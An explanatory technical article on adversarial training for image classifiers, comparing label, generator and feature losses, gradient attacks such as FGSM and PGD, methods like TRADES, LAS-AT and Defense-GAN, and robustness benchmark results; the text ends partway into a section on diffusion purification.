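# Label, generator and feature losses in adversarial training, and why some combinations fail against gradient attacks

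## Three loss terms and two kinds of disturbance

Adversarial training is a family of methods for making neural networks give correct answers even when someone tampers with their inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. A classifier can score well on ordinary photographs and still fail on one in which an attacker has changed every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. Such an input is called an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the gradient-based search for adversarial examples to 2013, when two research groups discovered it independently. Adversarial training generates these examples while the network is learning and trains it to answer them correctly.

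The correction can use three kinds of loss. A label term penalises predicting the wrong class. A generator term penalises the difference between the clean image and a reconstruction made from the disturbed one. A feature term penalises the difference between the network's internal activations for the clean image and for the disturbed one. Researchers have used these terms alone and together, with very different results. Networks trained with some combinations keep their accuracy under random noise but lose nearly all of it under gradient attacks.

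### Classifiers, features and generators

An image x is a list of pixel values, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations, or features, and fₗ(x) denotes those at layer l. The last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability.

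Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. For classification the usual choice is cross-entropy:

L(θ, x, y) = −log p(y given x)

Here y is the correct class and θ stands for all the network's weights. The loss is 0 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Gradient descent changes θ in small steps that lower the average loss over the training images.

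A generator, or decoder, is a network that outputs an image or something close to one. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, placed one in front of an existing classifier. Their denoiser estimates the disturbance in an incoming image, subtracts it, and passes the result to the classifier. A network in this position is called a purifier.

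The generator can also be part of the classifier. *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback* (Huang, Gornet and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that classifies an image, runs backwards from the logits to regenerate the features of an early layer, and then classifies again with the regenerated features mixed in. In its adversarial training, the reconstruction target is that early layer's features, computed from the clean image, rather than the pixels.

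### Random noise and gradient attacks

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every pixel:

x′ = x + σz

Each entry of z comes from the standard normal distribution, and σ sets the noise strength. The noise distribution does not depend on the classifier, so measuring noise robustness, the accuracy on images with this noise, only requires drawing samples and counting correct predictions.

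An attacker with access to the network can do better than chance. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, can just as easily compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, written ∇ₓL. For each pixel it gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

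x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Every pixel moves by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The projection Π pulls the image back whenever a step moves it too far from the original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from a random point near the image. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used 7 steps in training and 20 in their hardest test.

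The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on the norm. Under the L-infinity norm, every pixel may change by up to ε at once, so the projection clips each pixel to within ε of its original value x, from x − ε to x + ε. Under the L2 norm, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it over many. PGD works with both norms, but for L2 the step usually follows the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length, instead of its sign.

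Common L-infinity budgets are 8/255 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. Budgets have a natural ceiling because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget, so it is hard to interpret without knowing both.

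*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls threat models based on norm budgets highly limited, since real attackers need not keep to small pixel changes. It still defends them as a useful exercise, because a network that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. The paper also explains why random testing cannot replace an attack. If a system fails on one random disturbance in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, whereas an attacker searches for it deliberately.

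### A linear classifier worked by hand

A very simple classifier shows how the norms and attacks fit together. It has 10,000 pixels, two classes (+1 and −1) and a single score:

s(x) = w·x + b

The score is the sum of each pixel times its weight, plus a constant b. A positive score means class +1. If each of the 10,000 weights is either +0.01 or −0.01, the L2 norm of the weights is √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1, and their L1 norm, the sum of their absolute values, is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. An image of class +1 with a score of exactly 1 has a margin of 1, the amount by which the score must fall before the prediction can flip.

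FGSM subtracts ε from every pixel with a positive weight and adds ε to every pixel with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by 0.01ε, so all 10,000 together lower it by 100ε. An ε of 0.01 brings the score to zero, and any larger ε flips the class. On the usual scale of 255 brightness steps, 0.01 is about two and a half steps.

Under an L2 budget, the score can fall by at most the budget times the L2 norm of the weights. The attacker therefore needs a change of L2 length 1. In this example that is the same change as before, because moving each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01 gives an L2 length of 1.

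Goodfellow and colleagues showed more generally that, with n pixels and an average weight size of m, changing each pixel by at most ε can shift the score by up to ε·m·n. This worst-case shift grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel's change stays the same. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out.

For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact worst-case perturbation within an L-infinity budget. PGD can't improve on it, because the gradient points the same way everywhere. In a deep network, the gradient's direction varies with the input, so a single long step can miss adversarial inputs that several short steps would find.

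### What the attacker knows

The same formula can give a strong or weak attack, depending on which network's gradient it uses. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. NIST's definition includes knowledge of any defences in place, so it covers adaptive attacks, which are designed against the whole defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker gets round this restriction by computing adversarial examples on a substitute network and trying them on the target.

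Attacks are much stronger when they use the network's own gradients. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, then ran 7-step PGD at a budget of 8/255 with gradients from three sources. Accuracy fell to 50.0% with the network's own gradients and to 64.2% with those of an independently trained copy. It stayed at 86.0% with those of a copy trained only on clean images, so that test alone would have made the network seem almost unaffected by the attack.

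An attacker may know the classifier perfectly without knowing that a purifier stands in front of it. Liao and colleagues computed their "white-box" test attacks on undefended classifiers, then passed the images through the denoiser. They acknowledge in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the proper word for such attacks. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, reply that security against an oblivious attacker is not useful, since even a black-box attacker is allowed to know that a defence exists. An adaptive attack on a purifier would follow the gradient through both the purifier and the classifier.

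Carlini and colleagues treat the adaptive evaluation as the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence. Standard attacks with default settings can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as gradient masking, where the gradients do not lead the attack to harmful inputs that still exist nearby. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) built a separate attack for each of thirteen published defences, and NIST reports that all thirteen were defeated. The 2020 paper concludes that a claim of robustness needs a strong adaptive test, but not that the techniques used in these defences are worthless.

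### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights with a low average loss on the images as they are. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the objective:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the budget allows. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. If the inner maximum is small for every image, no allowed change can do much harm, whatever method the attacker uses.

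The two parts alternate in practice. The trainer takes a batch of images, runs PGD on them against the current weights, and then takes a gradient step on the attacked images as if they were fixed data. By Danskin's theorem, this step is a valid descent direction for the whole problem if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the procedure still lowered the worst-case loss steadily. It is slow, however, because seven PGD steps require seven extra gradient computations for each batch.

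Goodfellow and colleagues derived the inner maximum for a linear classifier in closed form, so finding it requires no search. For an image of class +1, the worst-case loss is log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − s(x))), where ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights. With a score s(x) of 1 and a norm of 100, the clean loss is 0.31. At ε = 0.01, the worst-case loss is 0.69, the same as if the classifier gave each class a probability of 1/2.

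For deep networks, PGD gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum, because a better attack may exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

### The general objective

All three terms fit into one weighted sum:

total loss = a · L(θ, u, y) + b · ‖G(u) − x‖ + c · ‖fₗ(u) − fₗ(x)‖

The terms are, in order, the label, generator and feature losses. G is the generator, x is the clean image and u is the input the network receives. The weights a, b and c set the balance between the terms, and a weight of zero removes its term. Depending on the method, the generator term may target early features instead of pixels, and the distance may be a sum of absolute or squared differences. The feature term may also compare logits or output probabilities, which are the activations at the end of the network.

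Huang and colleagues used all three loss terms. On CIFAR-10 they weighted the cross-entropy on attacked images at 1.0, the reconstruction losses at 0.1 and the cross-entropy on clean images at 0.05. Some of the reconstruction losses compare activations at several layers, so they serve as a feature term, although the activations for the attacked image come from the generator and only those for the clean image are ordinary activations.

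Two methods with the same terms can still differ in three ways that matter at least as much as the terms themselves.

One is the input u, which may be clean, noisy or attacked, and need not be the same for every term. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and attacked images equal weight in the label term. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, replaced 16 images in every batch of 32 with attacked versions and gave each of these a weight of 0.3. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) presents TRADES, which adds to the clean label term a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for a clean and an attacked image. Zhang, Xing and colleagues also re-implemented an earlier method that penalises a comparable difference but makes the second image with Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10,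 under 20-step PGD, the noise-based method had 0.15% robust accuracy and TRADES had 56.61%. The two methods differ in other details, but these probably don't explain such a large gap. On clean images the noise-based method was more accurate, at 94.64% against 84.92% for TRADES.

Methods also differ in the loss that the training attack maximises, which need not be the loss that training then minimises. Adversarial logit pairing, which Zhang and colleagues compare with their own method, TRADES, searches for an image that raises the label loss, then penalises the distance between the clean and attacked logits. The TRADES attack maximises the difference between the clean and attacked outputs. At the clean image this difference is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so a gradient attack that starts there has no direction to follow, and Zhang and colleagues start from a slightly noisy copy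 instead. Huang and colleagues attack only the first forward pass of their network, so their training attack leaves out the generator's feedback loop.

The last difference is which weights training may change. Liao and colleagues trained the same denoiser design with a pixel loss, a feature loss, a logit loss and a label loss. In every case the classifier stayed frozen and training changed only the denoiser's weights, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) states explicitly for the label loss. A feature loss in this design therefore affects which disturbances the denoiser removes, but does not make the classifier's own features more stable. Liao and colleagues also prepared their 210,000 attacked training images in advance, using undefended classifiers. Because the denoiser never trained against an attack on itself, its training did not solve the min-max problem for the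 whole system.

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained the feature extractor itself. CLIP maps images and text to vectors in one shared space. Their method, FARE, searches for the attacked image whose vector is farthest from the one the original CLIP gives the clean image, then trains the image encoder to reduce that distance. The original encoder stays frozen, so the target vectors don't change.

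### The seven combinations

Only the label term contains y. The other two can teach a network to restore an image or to keep its activations stable, but learning to classify requires a label term, though it can come from an earlier stage of training. The classifier that follows the denoiser of Liao and colleagues had already learned its classes from labels. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and text, using the text in place of labels. It classifies by comparing an image's vector with the vectors of prompts such as "A photo of" followed by a class name.

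| Terms | What training can do in principle | What it cannot do alone | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Learn to classify, and to resist attack if the inputs are attacked | Restore an image, or control the hidden layers directly | Mądry and colleagues |
| Generator | Learn to restore clean images | Classify, or tell which leftover errors matter to a classifier | Liao and colleagues, pixel loss |
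| Feature | Keep activations stable, and preserve what a frozen target network already knows | Learn classes from scratch | Schlarmann and colleagues |
| Label + generator | Learn to classify and to restore | Control directly the layers between input and output | Huang and colleagues, training on clean images |
| Label + feature | Learn to classify with stable activations | Restore an image | Zhang and colleagues |
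| Generator + feature | Restore images in a way that also suits a frozen classifier | Learn classes from scratch | |
| Label + generator + feature | Learn all three tasks | Ensure that the tasks do not compete for the same weights | Huang and colleagues, adversarial training |

The feature term has a trivial solution. A network that gives the same activations for every image has zero feature loss but is useless. A frozen target rules this out, because the target's activations differ from image to image. A label term discourages this solution by penalising the network for giving every image the same label.

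Zhang and colleagues constructed a small example in which no classifier can be both perfectly stable and perfectly accurate. The inputs lie on a line, and the correct class alternates every ε. The most accurate classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker with budget ε can fool it on all of them. A classifier that always outputs "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attacker.

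A label term penalizes constant predictions but doesn't rule them out. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD on MNIST, the networks learned to predict the same class for every image, although they could learn to classify accurately when trained on clean images.

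## The label term: training on the attacker's worst case

The simplest form of adversarial training uses only the label term, which is ordinary cross-entropy computed on attacked images instead of clean ones. The networks at the top of the public robustness rankings still use this loss or a close variant.

### One step of PGD training

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues gave their 7-step training attack a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, with pixel values from 0 to 255. Each training step runs this attack from a random starting point with the weights fixed, then updates the weights on the resulting images and their original labels:

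θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here η is the learning rate. Seven attack steps can move a pixel by up to 14, and the allowed range is 16 wide, so the attack can cross most of the range from any starting point.

The attack changes which images affect the weights most during training. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's logit is p − 1, where p is the predicted probability of that class. If an image has p = 0.99 when clean and p = 0.10 after the attack, the size of this gradient grows from 0.01 to 0.90, so an image that would barely affect the weights in ordinary training now has a large effect.

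The worst-case label loss limits how often an attack can succeed. An attack succeeds when some other class gets at least as high a probability as the correct one. The correct class then has a probability of at most 1/2, so the cross-entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the worst-case loss for an image is below 0.69, no allowed change can flip its class. Across a dataset, the share of images that an attacker can flip is at most the average worst-case loss divided by 0.69, so an average of 0.2 would limit the robust error to 29%. Generator and feature losses give no such bound by themselves, because a small reconstruction error or a small shift in the activations can still flip the class if the classifier is sensitive to it.

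The bound can be loose, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A confidently misclassified image can have a loss of 5 but counts as only one error. The bound also requires the true worst case, and PGD may miss it. To see how much PGD misses, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers, although the adversarial images PGD produced were far apart. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD would resist any attack that relies only on gradients of the loss.

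Even after adversarial training, a longer search for adversarial examples finds more errors. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that its CIFAR-10 network had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, which takes one step, and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. On MNIST, accuracy under PGD fell from 93.2% with 40 steps and one start to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts.

### TRADES: separating accuracy from stability

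PGD training replaces clean images with attacked ones, which leaves no direct way to set the balance between clean and robust accuracy. TRADES sets it with a weight, β, on the penalty that it adds to the clean label term. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, write the objective in its usual form:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ L(θ, x, y) + β · maximum over δ in S of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

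Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of p(x) · log( p(x) / p(x + δ) ). It is zero when the two lists are identical. Zhang and colleagues write the weight β as 1/λ.

Zhang and colleagues split the robust error into natural error, the share of images the network misclassifies even without an attack, and boundary error, the share it classifies correctly but so close to a decision boundary that an attacker can push them across. The clean cross-entropy term targets the natural error, and the divergence term targets the boundary error.

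Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one. PGD training assigns a loss of 0.51. In TRADES, the clean loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, so with β = 6 the total is 1.46. If the network instead gives the correct class a probability of 0.3 on both images, the divergence is zero and only the clean loss of 1.20 remains. The divergence penalises a change in the prediction, whether or not the prediction is right. Like other feature terms, it needs no labels, and Zhang and colleagues note that it therefore also works on unlabelled images.

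They measured the effect of β with a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD:

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 raises robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4. Increasing it from 1 to 5 raises robust accuracy by only 6 more points and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, increasing β over the same range lowers clean accuracy by just 0.25 points, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the easier task.

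TRADES does not always beat plain PGD training. *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on the same architecture using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. On CIFAR-10, TRADES had 53.40% robust accuracy and PGD training had 51.69%. On CIFAR-100, PGD training did better, with 27.86% against 25.94% for TRADES. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) examines how some TRADES runs also look more robust under PGD than they are.

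Training for longer can also reduce robustness, an effect called robust overfitting. *Robustness Feature Adapter for Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports a TRADES run on CIFAR-10 in which the error on attacked test images began to rise after epoch 105 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), while the error on clean test images kept falling. A common remedy is to stop training early, as Jia and colleagues did for their PGD baseline.

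### What fails when the inner search is weak

The label term is limited by the strength of the attack that generates its images. Training with FGSM takes much less compute than training with PGD, but a one-step attack is predictable, and a network can lower its loss by exploiting that predictability.

Kurakin and colleagues found one way this happens. They trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes, using FGSM images. At a budget of 8/255, the attack raised the network's accuracy from 76.6% on clean test images to 88.7%. FGSM uses the true label to compute its step, and Kurakin and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to recognise the label from the pattern of the disturbance, an effect they called label leaking.

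The effect disappeared when they used a one-step attack that pushes the image towards the class the network assigns the lowest probability, which does not require the true label. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on attacked ones. But against an iterative version of the same attack, a network trained this way had 3.0% accuracy at 8/255, barely more than the 1.8% of a network with no adversarial training. Training on random disturbances, which involves no search, didn't help even against FGSM.

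Kurakin and colleagues also trained on iterative attacks but saw no benefit, and suggested that much larger models might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues later made this work on smaller datasets and also found that network size mattered. They explain that a robust classifier needs a more complicated decision boundary because it must separate whole neighbourhoods of images rather than single points.

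One-step training can also appear to work for many epochs and then collapse, which researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Xie, Wang and colleagues tracked this on CIFAR-10, testing with FGSM and with 50-step PGD from ten random starts (*Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer*, 2021). Around epoch 30, the FGSM-trained network's PGD accuracy dropped to 0% within one epoch, while its FGSM accuracy rose towards 100%. Starting FGSM from a random point delayed the collapse until around epoch 180.

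At the moment of collapse, the logits for FGSM and PGD images of the same photograph diverged sharply. Xie and colleagues infer that the network had fitted the narrow set of images FGSM produces and behaved arbitrarily elsewhere within the budget. The training loss falls at this point because the attack has stopped finding harmful inputs, even though they still exist.

Their fix adds a penalty on the distance between the two sets of logits. Only one image per batch needs a PGD version, made with three steps, so training takes little compute. The network took 30 minutes to train on a single consumer graphics card and had 46% accuracy under 50-step PGD.

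Whether one-step training works depends largely on the size of the budget. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for several one-step methods on CIFAR-10. Plain FGSM training had 61.58% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 and 0.00% at 8/255. This fits an observation by Mądry and colleagues that the loss is often close to linear within a small budget, so one step finds nearly the same images as many steps. At 8/255, a random start raised robust accuracy to 35.77%, and the 2025 paper's method, which changes the norm used to shape the step, reached 42.43%. At 10/255, accuracy with a random start also fell to zero.

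The collapse does not show up in clean accuracy. At 8/255, the plain FGSM network had 84.89% clean accuracy, the highest of the four methods tested.

### LAS-AT: extra label losses that choose the attack

If a weak attack can ruin training, a better-chosen one might improve it. Jia and colleagues tested this with LAS-AT (adversarial training with a learnable attack strategy). A second network, the strategy network, takes each training image as input and selects its PGD settings: a budget from 3 to 15, a step size from 1 to 6, and 3 to 15 steps. The classifier trains on the resulting images with the usual cross-entropy loss.

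The strategy network receives a reward with three parts, all based on cross-entropy:

- L₁ is the classifier's loss on the attacked image, so a more harmful attack scores higher.
- L₂ measures robustness after one update. The classifier takes a trial training step on the attacked image, faces a standard 10-step PGD attack, and scores higher if its loss is low.
- L₃ measures the same updated classifier on the clean image, again scoring higher if the loss is low.

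Only L₁ updates the classifier's weights. L₂ and L₃ affect it indirectly, by changing which attacks it trains on. Jia and colleagues removed them in turn, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Reward for the strategy network | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 81.83% | 53.88% | 49.06% |
| L₁ + L₂ | 81.54% | 53.98% | 49.34% |
| L₁ + L₃ | 81.90% | 53.89% | 49.20% |
| L₁ + L₂ + L₃ | 82.3% | 54.29% | 49.89% |

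Together, the two extra losses add 0.83 points under AutoAttack and about half a point of clean accuracy. The AutoAttack gain is more than the sum of their separate effects, 0.28 and 0.14 points. But the table gives only one figure per setting and no spread between runs, so differences this small are weak evidence about which loss matters more.

On a larger network, the full method raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.69% to 53.58% when added to PGD training, and from 53.40% to 54.15% when added to TRADES. The strategy network chose budgets across the whole range early in training and mostly large ones near the end. Training the ResNet-18 with the method took 365 minutes, compared with 261 for ordinary PGD training.

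### The best current results and what produced them

Comparisons between methods now usually rely on AutoAttack, because PGD alone can be misleading. One example is GAIRAT, which gives some training images more weight in the label loss than others. In tests by Jia and colleagues, GAIRAT had 60.64% accuracy under 10-step PGD but only 40.30% under AutoAttack, while plain PGD training had 56.07% and 51.69%.

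RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks networks by AutoAttack accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed it in July 2026. The top CIFAR-10 entry, at a budget of 8/255, had 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy. The top ImageNet entry, at the smaller budget of 4/255, had 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% clean accuracy. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so better results may exist elsewhere.

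Most of the gain on CIFAR-10 came from more data and larger networks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) kept the TRADES loss with β = 5 and a 10-step training attack. It varied the network's size from 6 million to 316 million weights, and also varied the number and quality of training images made by image generators. The best network trained on 300 million generated images and reached 74%, about 3 points above the previous record.

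The last increase, from 73.71% to 75.28%, came after training. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) inserts an operation before each activation function in the network that was then leading. The operation replaces any value close to its channel's average with the average itself, which removes small variations that an attacker could use. It doesn't use the loss, and the weights stay frozen.

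The table lists these results in order. A WideResNet is a standard image classifier, and the two numbers in its name are its depth and width.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Network | AutoAttack accuracy | Figure from |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | WideResNet-34-10 | 51.69% | Jia and colleagues |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 53.40% | Jia and colleagues |
| Earlier record without added data | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.20% | Jia and colleagues |
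| LAS-AT with weight perturbation | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.61% | Jia and colleagues |
| TRADES with synthetic images | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| TRADES with 300 million synthetic images | Larger WideResNet | 74% | Bartoldson and colleagues |
| Same approach, then MeanSparse | WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | Amini and colleagues |

Among the three WideResNet-70-16 rows, learned attack strategies added 0.41 points to the earlier record, while the network trained on synthetic images scored 13 points higher. The training recipes also differ in other ways, but the 13-point gap is far larger than any in this table that comes from changing the loss. One-step training remains well behind. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists the leaderboard's 2020 entry for FGSM with a random start at 43.21%.

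The MeanSparse gain deserves more caution because its operation has a zero gradient for values close to the average, so it may hinder gradient attacks as well as remove useful variations. One of AutoAttack's attacks needs no gradients, which provides a partial check.

On ImageNet, *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) reported a record of 38.61% at the same 4/255 budget. The top result rose by more than 23 points in two years, and MeanSparse again accounted for the last gain, from 59.56% to 62.12%. Added data probably explains less of this rise, since Bunzel counts 29 of the 30 ImageNet entries as using none. Network size is a likelier cause, as *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that larger models generally have higher AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet.

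Further scaling looks likely to require a great deal of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, and their best network needed more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Their fitted curves level off near 90% robust accuracy, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations.

They also found that people score only about 90% on the attacked images, because in roughly a tenth of cases the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. The label term uses the original label as the correct answer everywhere within the budget, so on these images it would train the network to give an answer that people reject.

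### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks rarely report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. Bunzel calculated this gap for 184 RobustBench entries, using published accuracies for the same or a similar architecture:

| Dataset and budget | Average change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | −7.59 points |
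| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | −8.52 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | −17.47 points |

About half of these comparisons use a related architecture because no figure exists for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 13.96 points and the L-infinity gap on CIFAR-10 grows slightly, to 7.92. The original PGD-trained network has a similar gap. Mądry and colleagues report 95.2% clean accuracy for the same architecture with ordinary training, 7.9 points more than with PGD training.

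The gap is also large for the best entries. The top CIFAR-10 network is 5.9 points below the most accurate ordinary classifier, and the top ImageNet network is 12.2 points below. These gaps reflect differences in architecture and data as well as the effect of adversarial training. The trade-off has eased, though. The current CIFAR-10 leader is more accurate than the main TRADES network of 2019, both on clean images and under attack.

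Mouton and colleagues offer evidence on why this drawback arises. They changed medical images slightly so that a trained classifier assigned each one to a randomly chosen wrong class, then labelled the images with those wrong classes and trained a new network on them. To a person, the new training set would look like ordinary images with the wrong labels. Yet the new network classified 59.24% of unaltered tissue images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. It must have learned from patterns that predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse.

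Adversarial training discourages a network from using such patterns, which lowers its accuracy on clean images. With TRADES at a budget of 4/255, clean accuracy fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on the tissue images and from 82.90% to 72.60% on retinal scans. Under AutoAttack, the ordinary networks classified almost no images correctly, while the TRADES networks had between 57% and 74% accuracy across the five datasets. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is and whether the robustness extends to disturbances other than the one used in training.

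## The generator term: restoring the clean image before classification

Unlike training with a label term, adding a purifier does not change the classifier, so one purifier can in principle protect several classifiers without retraining any of them.

How well a purifier appears to work depends heavily on whether the attack takes it into account. Most comparisons of purifier losses use oblivious attacks, which ignore the purifier, so their accuracy figures are much higher than they would be under an adaptive attack.

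### Denoisers trained on attacked images

The most direct design trains a network G on pairs, each made up of an attacked image x + δ and its clean original x, with a pixel loss:

‖G(x + δ) − x‖

DISCO, a purifier from 2022, uses only this loss and measures distance as the sum of absolute pixel differences. The loss includes no clean inputs, although a purifier in use also receives them. Chen and Lu (2025) argue in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* that such a network learns a typical correction, roughly −δ, and applies something similar to clean images. In their tests on CIFAR-10, DISCO lowered the classifier's clean accuracy from 94.78% to 89.26%.

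The network's architecture also limits what it can restore. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (Sivamani, 2019) trains an autoencoder, a network whose encoder compresses each 784-pixel image into 32 numbers and whose decoder rebuilds the image from them. The fine pattern of an attack can hardly survive this compression, but much of the picture is lost too. The denoiser of Liao and colleagues avoids this problem by estimating only the disturbance and subtracting it, so everything else stays in the image.

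Chen and Lu built a masked autoencoder purifier, or MAEP. During training it divides the attacked image into patches of 2 × 2 pixels, hides a random half of them, and reconstructs the whole clean image from the rest. The network has to remove the attack from the visible patches. It cannot copy the hidden patches from its input, so it has to infer them from their surroundings. At test time the purifier receives the complete image.

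### Defense-GAN: searching for the nearest image

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, proposed a purifier that needs no attacked images for training. It uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a short list of random numbers z into an image, and the discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. After training on clean images, the generator produces images that resemble them. To purify an incoming image u, Defense-GAN looks for the closest image that the generator can produce:

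z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − u‖²

The classifier then receives G(z*) instead of u. If the generator can produce a clean digit but not a digit covered in attack noise, its output nearest to u should be free of the noise.

The search takes a fixed number of gradient descent steps on z from several random starting points, minimising the distance between the generated image and the incoming one. Samangouei and colleagues mostly used 200 steps and ten starts. More steps improved accuracy on clean images. On attacked images, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of steps grew, because a long search also reproduced some of the attack noise.

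They compared Defense-GAN with MagNet, an earlier purifier based on autoencoders. For one of their MNIST classifiers, the accuracies under FGSM with a budget of 0.3 were:

| Attack | No purifier | MagNet | Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, computed on a substitute network | 63.4% | 69.4% | 93.1% |
| White-box, purifier known to the attacker | 21.7% | 19.1% | 98.8% |

The Defense-GAN column is suspicious because an attacker with full knowledge did less damage than one with almost none, even though the informed attacker could have reused the black-box images. The 98.8% white-box accuracy therefore cannot be the accuracy under the worst possible attack. The search probably weakened the white-box attack, since a gradient attack has to work backwards through all 200 steps. Samangouei and colleagues present this difficulty as an advantage and report that white-box accuracy drops to 94.7%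 with only 25 steps. Later attacks avoided this difficulty by approximating the search's gradient.

Defense-GAN also depends on how well the GAN covers the data. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small images of clothing, accuracy under the same black-box attack was between 37% and 59%, depending on the classifier and the substitute. This is partly because a change of 0.3, the attack's budget, makes many of these images hard even for people to recognise. With a budget of 0.1, one classifier reached 88.4%.

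### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. In training, it receives clean images mixed with Gaussian noise z:

xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · z

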